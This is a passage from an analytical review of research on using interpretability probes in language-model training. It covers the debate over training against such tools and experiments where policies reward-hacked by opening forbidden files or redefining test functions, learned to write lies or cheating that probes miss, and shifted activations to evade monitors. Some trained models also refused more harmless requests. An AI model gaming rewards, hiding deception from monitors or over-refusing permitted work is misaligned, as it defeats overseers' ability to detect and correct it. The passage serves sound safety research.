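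Making the missed lie rarer gives limited protection. If it began at one completion in 10,000, it would still overtake the honest answer once β fell below about 0.115. A run that sampled a million completions would produce it about a hundred times even without reinforcement. However, the example assumes that the labeller prefers the lie. If honest answers scored at least as well, a KL penalty would tend to keep the missed lie rare.

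Detaching the probe removes the direct gradient from the probe to the activations, as supporters say, but critics are right that the incentive to evade the probe remains. That incentive extends to the activations, at least when the probe reads the policy itself. Two policies that write identical text can receive different rewards if their activations differ, so the reward favours a representation that hides the lie, even though the algorithm has no gradient leading to it.

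The policy might still move away from the probe by accident. Suppose ordinary drift lowers the probe's score on one kind of lie. That lie now gets more reward, so the policy tells it more often, and the update may strengthen the internal features that produce it. The run has then kept a change that moved the activations away from the probe, even though no step aimed to do so. How often this happens is an empirical question. A frozen reader rules it out, because changes inside the policy can't affect the score of a given text. The policy can still learn to write lies that the reader's probe misses.

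Detaching may also have a disadvantage. When the direct term moves activations along one probe's direction, other probes may still work. But a lie whose wording gets past one probe may also get past others, particularly if developers fitted them all on the same labelled examples. Refitting on those examples may not help, because none of them resembles the new lie.

### The argument against training on interpretability tools

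Some writers are less concerned with the details of the gradient than with the decision to train on interpretability tools at all. These tools, which include probes, are methods for working out what a model is doing internally. In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on them the "Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, an essay by Steven Byrnes (2026), quotes the core of his case. Mowshowitz distinguishes a model's final output from the method that produced it and from the technique people use to analyse that method, and he argues that developers should train only on the final output. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

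Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. Developers can't learn everything they need to know about a model from its outputs, so they need tools that examine how it arrives at them.
2. Penalising what a tool detects rewards good behaviour, but it also rewards bad behaviour that the tool can't detect.
3. The tool has gaps, and enough training will find them.
4. After that, developers can't repair the tool or replace it with one that works.
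5. Losing it costs more than the improvement in behaviour is worth.

Nobody in the debate seriously disputes that developers need such tools, or that penalties reward evasion as well as improvement. Experiments have confirmed that models can learn to defeat some probes. In the passage, Mowshowitz warns that developers will rapidly lose their ability to know what is going on, but he doesn't separately defend the claim that they couldn't replace the lost tool. The argument depends on that claim, because if a developer could fit an equally good probe the next day, losing the old one would matter little.

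Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward versions of the method in language models, and expects an exception only if interpretability becomes robust enough that no bad thoughts go undetected. He defends research on a different design, modelled on the human brain. In his account, people store beliefs and desires separately and update them differently. A person's reward system can respond to the belief that a friend is suffering, but the reward doesn't directly rewrite that belief. Similarly, in the design he defends, the interpretability tool affects the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the part of the system that the tool reads.

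This resembles the case for detached probes and has a similar difficulty. In a footnote from February 2026, Byrnes concedes that if a plan for undetected deception arose by chance, reinforcement would make the system repeat it. A partly successful plan could also earn enough reward for the system to improve on it step by step. He still thinks the design has a better chance than a language model, because its reward can't directly create the plan. In a language model, by contrast, the weights that determine what it writes also determine the activations a probe reads, and the selection term changes them all. Researchers might try to confine these updates to the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters.

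### Replies from people who want to use the tools

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with treating all use of model internals in training as forbidden. His February 2026 essay, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, distinguishes using a probe directly in the loss from using it in the reward. He says that using the probe in the loss gives strong gradient signals on how to break it. He finds using it in the reward less worrying, but says he doesn't know how much harder this makes the probe to break.

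Nanda mainly argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want. Most people accept this for outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to reject it for internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify internally, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He also doubts that the tools are good enough yet to serve as a final test, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust. If he is right, spoiling one of these tools would do less harm than the argument for a ban assumes.

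Nanda also questions whether training will necessarily find the gaps. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. The probe must be very hard to defeat if defeating it is the only way to do well at the task, but if good behaviour would do nearly as well, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. The toy example supports this, since the missed lie spread only because the labeller rewarded it more than the truth.

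Critics usually respond that AI companies should have to show that training on probes is safe before they adopt it. They fear that companies will instead use any method that helps until someone demonstrates harm. Harm may be hard to detect, because when bad behaviour disappears after training on a probe, the model may have become better at hiding it, and ruling that out takes a detector that training hasn't affected. Nanda mainly defends research on these methods, and he didn't expect frontier developers to adopt them soon. He doesn't claim to answer the worry about deployment, and his defence doesn't answer it.

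Goodfire develops these methods commercially, but its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simply backpropagating through a probe makes the probe less effective while the behaviour remains. It argues that this approach works against gradient descent. If the training data imply that the model needs some concept, blocking one direction that expresses it will eventually fail, because the model will learn to express the concept another way. Goodfire instead wants to break each update into interpretable parts and choose which ones the model learns. It also points to its work on hallucinations, where a detached probe on a frozen reader supplied the reward.

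The derivation above supports using the frozen reader, which removes the direct term and keeps drift out of the reward. Choosing among the parts of an update is harder to defend because it depends on people having identified all the relevant parts and labelled them correctly. If they haven't, the optimization pressure can shift to the parts they missed or mislabelled.

To keep checks independent, Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools would need to use little compute because they run constantly, while a final test could use slower, more compute-intensive tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so a model that stopped fitting that assumption could defeat several of them at once.

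A more moderate position than a ban, which people on both sides could accept, is that developers may train on a probe as long as they keep other measures that don't fail in the same way, and check the model with those. This gives developers a reason to prefer training on probes to training on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. They can fit new probes at other layers or on other data, but if the incriminating thoughts no longer appear in the written reasoning, another monitor reading the same text won't find them. It is hard to establish that two measures fail independently, because even two probes with different weights may have learned from the same examples and share the same blind spots.

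### Whether a used probe can be replaced

After using a probe in training, developers can still replace it by fitting a new one, as they can after ordinary drift, unless the model has come to represent the property in a form that no probe of that kind can read.

Nanda is generally sympathetic to this research, but he worries most about methods that keep refitting the probe, for instance every 100 steps. A model trained against a frozen probe may evade it by moving its activations away from one fixed direction, and the developer can probably fit another probe afterwards. If the developer refits the probe during training, moving away from one direction no longer works. The model then has to improve its behaviour or become hard to read with any probe the developer fits. Nanda thinks refitting would probably make the training more effective, but would also be likely to produce models whose representations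 are hard to probe.

An argument from natural selection supports the same conclusion. Each round of training removes the bad behaviour that the current tool can detect, and the next round starts from whatever survives. After many rounds, the remaining bad behaviours could be the ones that the tools are worst at detecting.

Repeated escapes from probes don't necessarily end in an unreadable model. A representation's move from one linear direction to another doesn't particularly suggest that it will next become non-linear. It may move to a third direction, and the developer can refit the probe again. For the model to become unreadable, hiding from all linear probes would have to be easier to learn than either moving again or behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that fresh probes could still read the target property after training with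 repeated refits, and presents this as evidence against a categorical ban on training against probes.

The risk also depends on whether the gradient passes through the probe. If it does, every refit gives the algorithm a new direction along which to move the activations. Detaching the probe removes that direction, so a refit changes only which outputs earn a high reward, and Nanda's worry applies less strongly. Either way, the developer needs labels that don't come from the probe being replaced. If people label new completions using the old probe's scores, they will mark the lies it missed as honest, and the refitted probe will learn to miss them too.

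## What happened when a probe's score was the reward

Researchers have included a probe's score in the reward in several reinforcement learning experiments, most published in 2026. The policy almost completely stopped cheating in one experiment and lost nearly half its accuracy in another. Comparing the experiments requires knowing which model's activations the probe read, whether the researchers refitted it during training, how they measured behaviour independently of the probe, and how accurate the probe was afterwards.

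### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues used four probes in their hallucination experiment. They collected Gemma's long answers to questions on subjects such as law, history and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims, searched the web, and labelled each claim as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then fitted one probe to locate such claims and another to judge whether each one was a hallucination.

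When the second probe flags a claim, the policy receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemini graded examples of these replies too, and the researchers fitted two more probes to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. Only these two probes supplied reward during training. They took their inputs from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so they did not need refitting over the 360 training steps.

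The reward multiplied the probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so a reply that scored well on the probe but made no sense would get a low reward. The researchers also kept the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, because they expected good retractions to be easier to learn.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the policy hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves, each chosen by the reward probes as the best of 32 candidates, accounted for the other 13 points. The original Gemma reduced hallucinations by about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning.

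Gemini counted the hallucinations, so the result doesn't depend on the probes' scores. But Gemini had also labelled the data used to fit the probes, so the probes and the counts could share its mistakes. Prasad and colleagues audited examples by hand to guard against this. They also checked whether the policy had just become more cautious, and found that it made almost the same number of checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6).

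They give two reasons for thinking that the probes still work as monitors. First, the reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained policy. That comparison used one seed, and it tests how the probes rank candidates, not whether an old threshold still works. Second, when the monitoring probes read the trained policy, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations (precision), and they caught 56% of all hallucinations (recall). These figures can't be compared with the classification probe's AUROC before training, 0.94, which was measured on claims that Gemini had located.

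In Goodfire's post about the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations. The experiment can't support that comparison, because with a frozen reader, hiding anything internally would not have raised the policy's reward. The monitoring probes didn't contribute to the reward either, so their survival is evidence that ordinary drift was mild in this run. The paper is more careful and acknowledges that further optimization might eventually make evasion easier than changing behaviour.

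### Penalising a look at the answer

A later Goodfire study compared the frozen reader with the policy's own activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, a number puzzle. The model reads numbers from a file and must combine them into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gives only an interval containing the target. A second file contains the exact target, but the prompt forbids opening it.

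The model can also get full reward without cheating, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval. The researchers could measure cheating without a probe by checking whether the model opened the forbidden file.

For each attempt, they took the highest probe score at any token, M, and compared it with the other attempts at the same puzzle:

s = (M − average M in the group) / (standard deviation of M in the group)

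They then subtracted a multiple of s from the task reward. Adding the same amount to every score leaves s unchanged, so this simplest kind of drift does not affect the penalty. However, some attempts in a group will always score above its average, even if none of them involve cheating. To limit the effect of these meaningless differences, they reduced the weight of the penalty when the task rewards in a group varied little.

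They got the probe's direction in two ways. The first was to fit a logistic probe to permitted and forbidden tool calls by the original model. The second was to take the difference between average activations on honest and cheating solutions to unrelated coding tasks. The coding examples came from the research behind Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which proposes using such directions as monitors.

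Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. With a penalty along a real probe direction, cheating nearly vanished within about ten updates and honest solutions reached 96 to 98%. This was true for a detached probe on the policy, a probe with gradients passing through it, and a probe on a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B. Discarding cheating attempts before each update, with no penalty, worked in only one of three runs.

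The choice of method made much more difference to the probe. Fel and colleagues saved the original model's attempts and ran them through each checkpoint. When gradients passed through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. In the other variants it ended at 0.87 to 0.90. A linear probe refitted for the check reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint.

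The frozen reader is a useful control because it gave the policy no reward for changing its activations. The original probe still lost about as much accuracy as in the detached runs, which suggests that most of the smaller loss was ordinary drift. Some of it may also have come from scores shifting across the threshold, which balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish from a change in ranking.

The results were similar in a chess task that the models hadn't trained on, where a forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes, the model trained without a penalty in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%. So the penalty had taught the models more than to avoid one filename. But in both tasks the forbidden act was an obvious tool call that a simple program could have detected. The results don't show how well the method would suppress cheating that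 leaves no such trace.

### When the probe supplies the whole reward

In a second set of runs, Fel and colleagues removed the task reward. To make answers less harmful, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. The reward came from a direction separating harmful from safe answers, and a KL penalty kept the policy's text close to that of a reference model. One version computed the score from a frozen copy of the original model. Another computed it from the policy itself, with the score detached and the direction recomputed after every update.

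An independent grader, StrongREJECT, scored how harmful the answers were. With the frozen reader, the average score on one set of harmful requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models. With the comparison method, the loss from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the average scores were 0.16 and 0.19. That method passes gradients through a probe and refits the probe after each update.

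The larger reduction came with many more refusals of harmless requests. Fel and colleagues selected only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of one set of safe prompts. On safe prompts not used for selection, the Mistral model trained with the frozen reader answered 67%, compared with 91% for both the original model and the one trained with the probe loss. The gap was smaller for Llama, which answered 81% with the frozen reader and 86% with the probe loss.

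As in Countdown, the original probe still worked when its score was used only as a reward. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates, compared with 0.87 in training without a harm penalty. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe during training.

Fel and colleagues also isolated the effect of the gradient by adding a penalty to a loss based on the frozen copy. The penalty's gradient passed through the original probe into the policy's activations. With the penalty, the probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. The rest of the objective was the same, so the direct gradient probably caused the drop. All these harmfulness runs used one seed per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

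The results also confirm that rotation is a poor indicator of how well a probe still works. On Mistral, the direction between average harmful and average safe answers turned by about 50 degrees under the frozen-reader reward, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

### What a frozen reader leaves open

A frozen reader and its probe form a fixed function from text to a number:

r(x, y) = g(f₀(x, y))

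Here f₀ gives the frozen model's activations for prompt x and completion y, and g is the probe. The policy's weights don't appear in the formula, so drift in its representations can't make the probe stale.

In effect this is a reward model, and it has the usual weakness that a policy can move towards texts unlike those used to fit g and produce some that g scores wrongly. Fel and colleagues saw this in longer runs, where the policy began to produce long moralising passages or repeated refusals that scored as harmless but were useless as answers.

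Prasad and colleagues argue that probes are less exposed to this problem than conventional reward models. A large reward model can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which fail on new text, whereas a small probe on existing features can fit them in fewer ways. The argument is reasonable as far as fitting labels goes, but a probe's simplicity gives less protection once a policy starts optimizing for high scores, since even a very simple function can give a high score to strange text.

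If the reader is frozen, refitting on the old labelled texts would produce the same probe, because the reader's activations on those texts don't change. Refitting helps only if someone labels new completions from the current policy and adds them to the data. If the probe is on the policy itself, refitting on the old texts is enough to track changes in the activations, but the probe still needs new texts to cover changes in what the policy writes.

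The design requires a second model in memory and another pass over every completion. Prasad and colleagues wanted to avoid both after training, so they tested whether their reward probes also worked on the policy's activations.

### A benchmark where most runs still cheated

Wong, Engels and Nanda got much worse results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The model could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests so that any program passes. The researchers could run the real tests separately, which gave them reliable labels for cheating.

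The probe was a small non-linear network that read the policy's own activations. It was fitted on data from other tasks and stayed fixed during training. Whenever its score crossed a threshold, the policy's reward was reduced by a penalty. Each experiment used ten seeds. Most runs with the probe penalty still ended in cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the original model.

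Results had been more promising on an earlier benchmark with the same loophole, where a probe penalty kept cheating near zero. That benchmark used three seeds and 200 training steps instead of 400. But in the runs that did end in cheating, the monitors (probes and language-model judges taken together) lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy during training, while in the other runs their accuracy changed little. It was unclear whether the policy had learned from the reward to avoid the monitor, or whether a probe had lost accuracy only because the policy's representations had drifted.

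Wong and colleagues split evasion of the probe into two parts, one from the policy's text and one from its representation. They first ran the policy's text through the original model and scored the activations with the probe. A low score on a cheating answer means that the text itself gets past the probe. They then compared that score with the probe's score on the policy's own activations for the same text. If the policy's score is lower, its representation has changed in a way that helps it evade the probe.

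The policy first learned to write cheating answers that the probe missed. The scores from the policy's activations did not fall below those from the original model's until cheating had become common. They were lower by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detached penalty is enough to teach a policy to change its representations.

This conflicts with *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, which found that such changes arise from drift with or without a probe penalty and that the penalty only encourages evasive text. Wong and colleagues have some evidence for their reading. The gap tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.24, about 6% of the variance). When they discarded flagged completions instead of penalising them, no gap appeared even though some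 runs still cheated, so learning to cheat doesn't always lower the scores.

The result for discarded completions has another possible explanation. Cheating answers that pass this filter already score low on the original model, so their scores may have little room to fall further. Training on cheating could also change how the model represents it, perhaps as less deceptive, and a probe fitted to deception would then give lower scores even without a penalty. In public discussion of these experiments, one researcher reported that scores on fixed examples of cheating fell by 0.17 after training with no probe. A proper test has to compare the same texts in matched runs with and without the penalty.

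A further experiment favours the pressure explanation. Wong and colleagues fitted a new probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs without a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the new probe in the reward, the policy neither cheated nor drifted away from the probe. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe also suppressed cheating, but the gap reached −0.32. If cheating never became common in those seven runs, what the model learned from cheating is unlikely to have caused the gap.

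The type of error a monitor made mattered as much as its accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random 10% or 30% of the true labels. These did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. Strengthening the penalty was not a simple fix either, since 40% of runs with a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score ended with a policy that gave only wrong answers.

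The benchmark's biography task shows how changes in the text can make a probe less effective. The reward increased with detail as well as accuracy, so the policy learned to invent facts. The probe caught 68% of bad answers in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Even with a better-designed intervention, the probe reduced hallucination by only 9 percentage points.

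A probe's false-alarm rate can also change during training. *hacktrace* (2026) also subtracts a probe's score from the reward in coding tasks, and compares two probes by how heavily they penalise honest solutions. In one setting, its main probe penalised honest solutions more often than the alternative during the first 20 steps, but less often late in training. Someone comparing the two only at the start would have chosen the probe with more false alarms for most of the run.

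### A good selector can be a bad reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project report from a Stanford reinforcement learning course, gives a clear example of failure, though on a very small model. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, using a program to check its answers. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning could then separate correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.98.

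When the model made 16 attempts at each problem and the probe chose one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the same probe's score replaced the answer checker as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, with the decline starting around step 40. In a run that started from the model before its first round of reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 22 points. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to the policy learning to produce the stylistic features that had accompanied correct answers when they fitted the probe, without producing the correct answers.

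Using a probe's score as a reward has different results from using it to choose among attempts because a reward can change the output more. An answer can only be chosen from 16 attempts if it appears among them, so its probability can rise at most sixteenfold. If a kind of wrong answer that the probe scores highly makes up 0.1% of attempts, the probe will choose it at most 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes the answer more common in the next batch. The success of Prasad and colleagues' probes in choosing among 32 corrections is therefore only weak evidence of how they would withstand longer training.

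The students also tested whether training had given the probe's direction a causal role. Before the probe became the reward, adding its direction to the activations affected accuracy no differently from adding a random one. Afterwards, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. They see this as a sign of damage from optimization. But the first test used only 97 prompts, and 8 points is about one standard error in a test that small.

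Multiplying the probe's score by the answer checker's result prevented the collapse. The checker gives a wrong answer at most 0.1 points out of 1, so no probe score can give a wrong answer a high reward. But the gain in accuracy over the checker alone was not statistically significant, and the method still needs the checker, which the probe is supposed to replace.

Another experiment, on arithmetic, shows that a probe may add little when the answer can be verified. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned to exploit a faulty checker by copying a wrong number printed in the prompt. A probe fitted afterwards detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the prompt caught every case. When the checker also demanded several lines of working, the policy solved the problems honestly instead of learning to disguise the copied answer. The probe was never part of the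 reward, and the experiment used one small model and single runs.

### What differed between successes and failures

The table compares the main runs in which a probe's score entered the reward without its gradient.

| Experiment | Activations read | Refitted in training | Behaviour | Original probe on the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, hallucination | Frozen copy | No | Policy alone hallucinates 10% less | Chooses corrections equally well |
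| Fel and colleagues, forbidden file | Policy or frozen model | No | Cheating nearly gone | Balanced accuracy down from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 |
| Fel and colleagues, harmfulness | Frozen copy | No | Little harm, more refusals | AUROC down from 0.87 to 0.84–0.85 |
| Fel and colleagues, harmfulness | Policy | After every update | Little harm, more refusals | AUROC down from 0.87 to 0.84–0.85 |
| Wong and colleagues, programming | Policy | No | Most runs cheat | Scores 0.24 lower than on the original model |
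| Yeung and Ramaswamy, arithmetic | Policy | No | Accuracy down 22–25 points | No longer tracks correct answers |

Freezing the reader can't be the whole explanation, since the detached probe on the policy did about as well in both of Fel and colleagues' tasks. Having a good alternative to cheating seems to matter more. In Countdown, the honest method was easy to learn and earned as much as cheating. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, the original model solved only about 20% of the problems, while cheating worked on any of them. Making the problems easier reduced the share of runs that cheated from 100% to 60%, even without a monitor. This fits Neel Nanda's argument that a probe only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn.

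The rest of the reward also matters. Prasad and colleagues gave no reward for hallucinating and required replies to stay legible and relevant, whereas the biography task rewarded extra detail, even when it was invented. After the Stanford students removed the answer checker, nothing else in their reward favoured correct answers. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness reward similarly didn't require answers to be useful, and their policy also deteriorated when training went on long enough.

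Differences in measurement explain some of the disagreement over detached probes. Fel and colleagues tested their probes on fixed texts that the trained policy had not written, while Wong and colleagues used text that the policy had written while learning to evade the probe. Testing on fixed texts could miss a change that affects only new kinds of cheating. The two studies also used different probes, and their policies spent different amounts of time cheating under a penalty.

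Very little of this evidence concerns refitting. In the table, only Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs on the policy's own activations included refitting during training, and each refit recomputed a single direction from the same kind of labelled answers. These runs covered two models with one seed per setting. The original probe ended up about as accurate as it did in runs with a frozen reader, which needed no refitting.

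## Refitting the probe while the model trains

A frozen reader avoids the need to track the policy's activations, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses one to train a model that generates training tasks. Developers who want to train on the policy's own activations have to decide what to do with the probe each time the model changes. There are three main options:

- A frozen probe keeps the weights it had before training.
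- An updated probe continues from its last weights after each model update, learning from the current model's activations.
- For a probe refitted from scratch, the developer discards the old weights after each model update and fits new ones on the current activations.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (ETH Zurich and Tübingen, September 2026) compares these options most fully. The model writes its own completions during training, as in reinforcement learning. However, the probe is part of the loss and gradients pass through it into the model, so the results may not carry over to a detached probe in the reward.

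### The loop

Training with a refitted probe goes as follows:

1. Run a set of labelled texts through the starting model and fit the probe to the activations.
2. Give the current model a batch of prompts and let it write completions.
3. Score the completions with the probe, holding the probe's weights fixed.
4. Use the scores to update the model.
5. Run the labelled texts through the updated model to get new activations.
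6. Refit the probe on those activations, either from its last weights or from scratch, and return to step 2.

With a frozen probe, the developer skips steps 5 and 6. A detached probe changes only step 4, which then uses the score as a reward.

The refit comes before the next round of scoring, so the probe always matches the model that writes the completions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same order for a text-based scorer, calibrating it to the policy's current outputs at each iteration before using it to compute rewards.

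### Models, data and loss

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers trained against two properties, harmfulness and dishonesty. For harmfulness they needed models that would comply with harmful requests, so they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developer had released without built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the directions that produce refusals (abliteration). For dishonesty they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, without modifying it first.

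The harmfulness probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 benign completions in a public dataset, BeaverTails. The honesty probes learned from a part of Liars' Bench that contains instructed deception. Every token gets the label of its completion, y = +1 for harmful or dishonest and y = −1 otherwise, and the probe minimises the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y·z)

where z is the probe's score. A harmful token with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, and one with a score of 1 or more adds nothing. When it's the model's turn to train, each token of its completions gets the penalty described earlier, max(0, 1 + z). The model's full loss is

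L = L_probe + β · L_KL

The KL term compares the current model with the original only on answers to ordinary, harmless requests, unlike the usual penalty on sampled completions. This protects general ability without tying the model to its old answers to harmful requests. The researchers set β to 16 for Mistral and Qwen and to 4 for Llama.

Training was short, with 50 model updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Each update used 16 prompts, half of them harmful (or, for honesty, dishonest), and changed only rank-64 LoRA adapters. The researchers trained a single linear probe for 5,000 steps at the start and another 2,000 after each model update. They also tried groups of 16 probes, which flag a token if any member does, and trained each group for 3,000 steps at the start and 500 after each update. In the non-linear version, the probes took their input from a small extra layer, which the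 updates left unchanged.

A single updated probe therefore takes about 100,000 training steps over a harmfulness run. These steps still need little compute because the probe has only about 4,000 weights. Running the labelled texts through the model again probably needs more. If every refit uses all 1,500 texts, the model processes 75,000 texts for refitting over 50 updates, while generating only 800 completions.

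### What refitting did to behaviour

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models remained harmful. Their average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 on 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests for every model and type of probe. The score fell much further with refitted probes.

For each run, the researchers then picked the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They tested these checkpoints on 40 harmful requests from another benchmark, ClearHarm:

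| Probe during training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated from last weights | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals intact scored 0.09 on the same requests. Of the models trained by DPO on 750 pairs of completions, Mistral scored 0.15 and Llama scored 0.52.

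The frozen probes failed because of the kind of shift described earlier. In the Llama run, harmful and benign scores were both below the fixed threshold within about five model updates. Refitting stops the model from lowering the loss this way for long, because the labelled texts shift too and refitting adjusts the probe's constant b to match. For a lasting reduction, the model has to make its own completions look more like the labelled benign texts than the harmful ones.

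The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say something else. In one test, the model is told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen wrote the article and invented whistleblowers as support, while a probe-trained version objected that the dinosaur was real. The share of answers consistent with the model's stated beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and to 0.75 with 16 linear ones.

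These honesty figures are less certain than the harmfulness results. The researchers chose each checkpoint by its MASK score and reported that same score, which favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the differences between types of probe could be due to chance. All the honesty runs used updated probes, so they don't show whether a frozen probe would have done worse.

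### Whether the property stayed readable

During the harmfulness runs, the direction of the refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes were following a rotating representation, but some of the turn may come from the fitting itself. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to the same unchanged model, each on a different sample of 500 texts, and found an average cosine of 0.25 between them, which is an angle of about 75 degrees. The refitted probes were trained on the same texts each time, so they should vary less. Repeatedly refitting a probe on a model that isn't training would show how much its direction changes from fitting alone.

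Fresh linear probes fitted on the selected checkpoints provide better evidence. On models trained against updated probes, the fresh probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the starting models. For honesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Each figure is for the best layer, on held-out texts from the dataset used to fit the probes. The trained models did not write those texts, so the test doesn't cover any new forms of harmful behavior they may have learned.

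The researchers repeated the test on other collections of texts. The largest drop was from 0.97 to 0.91, for Mistral trained against 16 probes and tested on completions of its training prompts. On MASK, a fresh honesty probe scored only 0.69 to 0.72, but the score was already low on the original Qwen, at 0.73. Honesty therefore improved on lies that the probes detect poorly, which suggests that the model learned to do more than avoid the instructed lies in Liars' Bench.

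These results are weak evidence against Neel Nanda's prediction that repeated refits would tend to produce models that are hard to probe. Fifty small updates may not be enough to stop a linear probe from detecting a property, and the paper leaves stronger optimization as an open question. Refitting changed the models' behaviour, but it wasn't what kept them readable, since fresh probes did equally well on models trained against frozen probes.

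### Side effects

The trained models seldom refused harmful requests outright. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints with updated probes. More often, they interpreted the request as something harmless. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. It answered other requests with code that looked like the malware the user wanted but didn't work.

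Many responses, especially from Mistral, repeated one sentence over and over or counted upwards until the text ended. Such broken text can't help anyone do harm, so it gets a low StrongREJECT score, which accounts for part of Mistral's apparent improvement. The penalty doesn't specify what the model should write, so a clear refusal earns no more than gibberish. In the honesty runs, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

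Responses to harmless requests degraded less. The models refused at most 6% of safe prompts written to sound dangerous. But with a single updated probe, instruction following fell from 0.45 to 0.39 on Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.51 on Llama. The average over three tests understates this loss.

The researchers tried two attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the prompt, and prefilling starts the model's answer with a compliant opening. Models trained against updated probes scored no higher than 0.14 under either attack, while the original Llama scored 0.59 under prefilling. However, the researchers did not adapt the attacks to their training method, and they warn that attackers have defeated other activation-based defences by optimizing against them.

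Removing refusal directions also had little effect on models trained against updated probes, changing their scores by −0.03 to +0.07. The same procedure raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The models trained with refits from scratch were less resistant, and three of the four scores rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

Ordinary fine-tuning undid the training much more easily. After 75 further steps on 400 harmless conversations, the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama stayed at 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the further training overrode a small change to a model that was harmful underneath. A developer using this method would need to apply it last, or recheck behaviour after every later stage of training.

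### How often to refit

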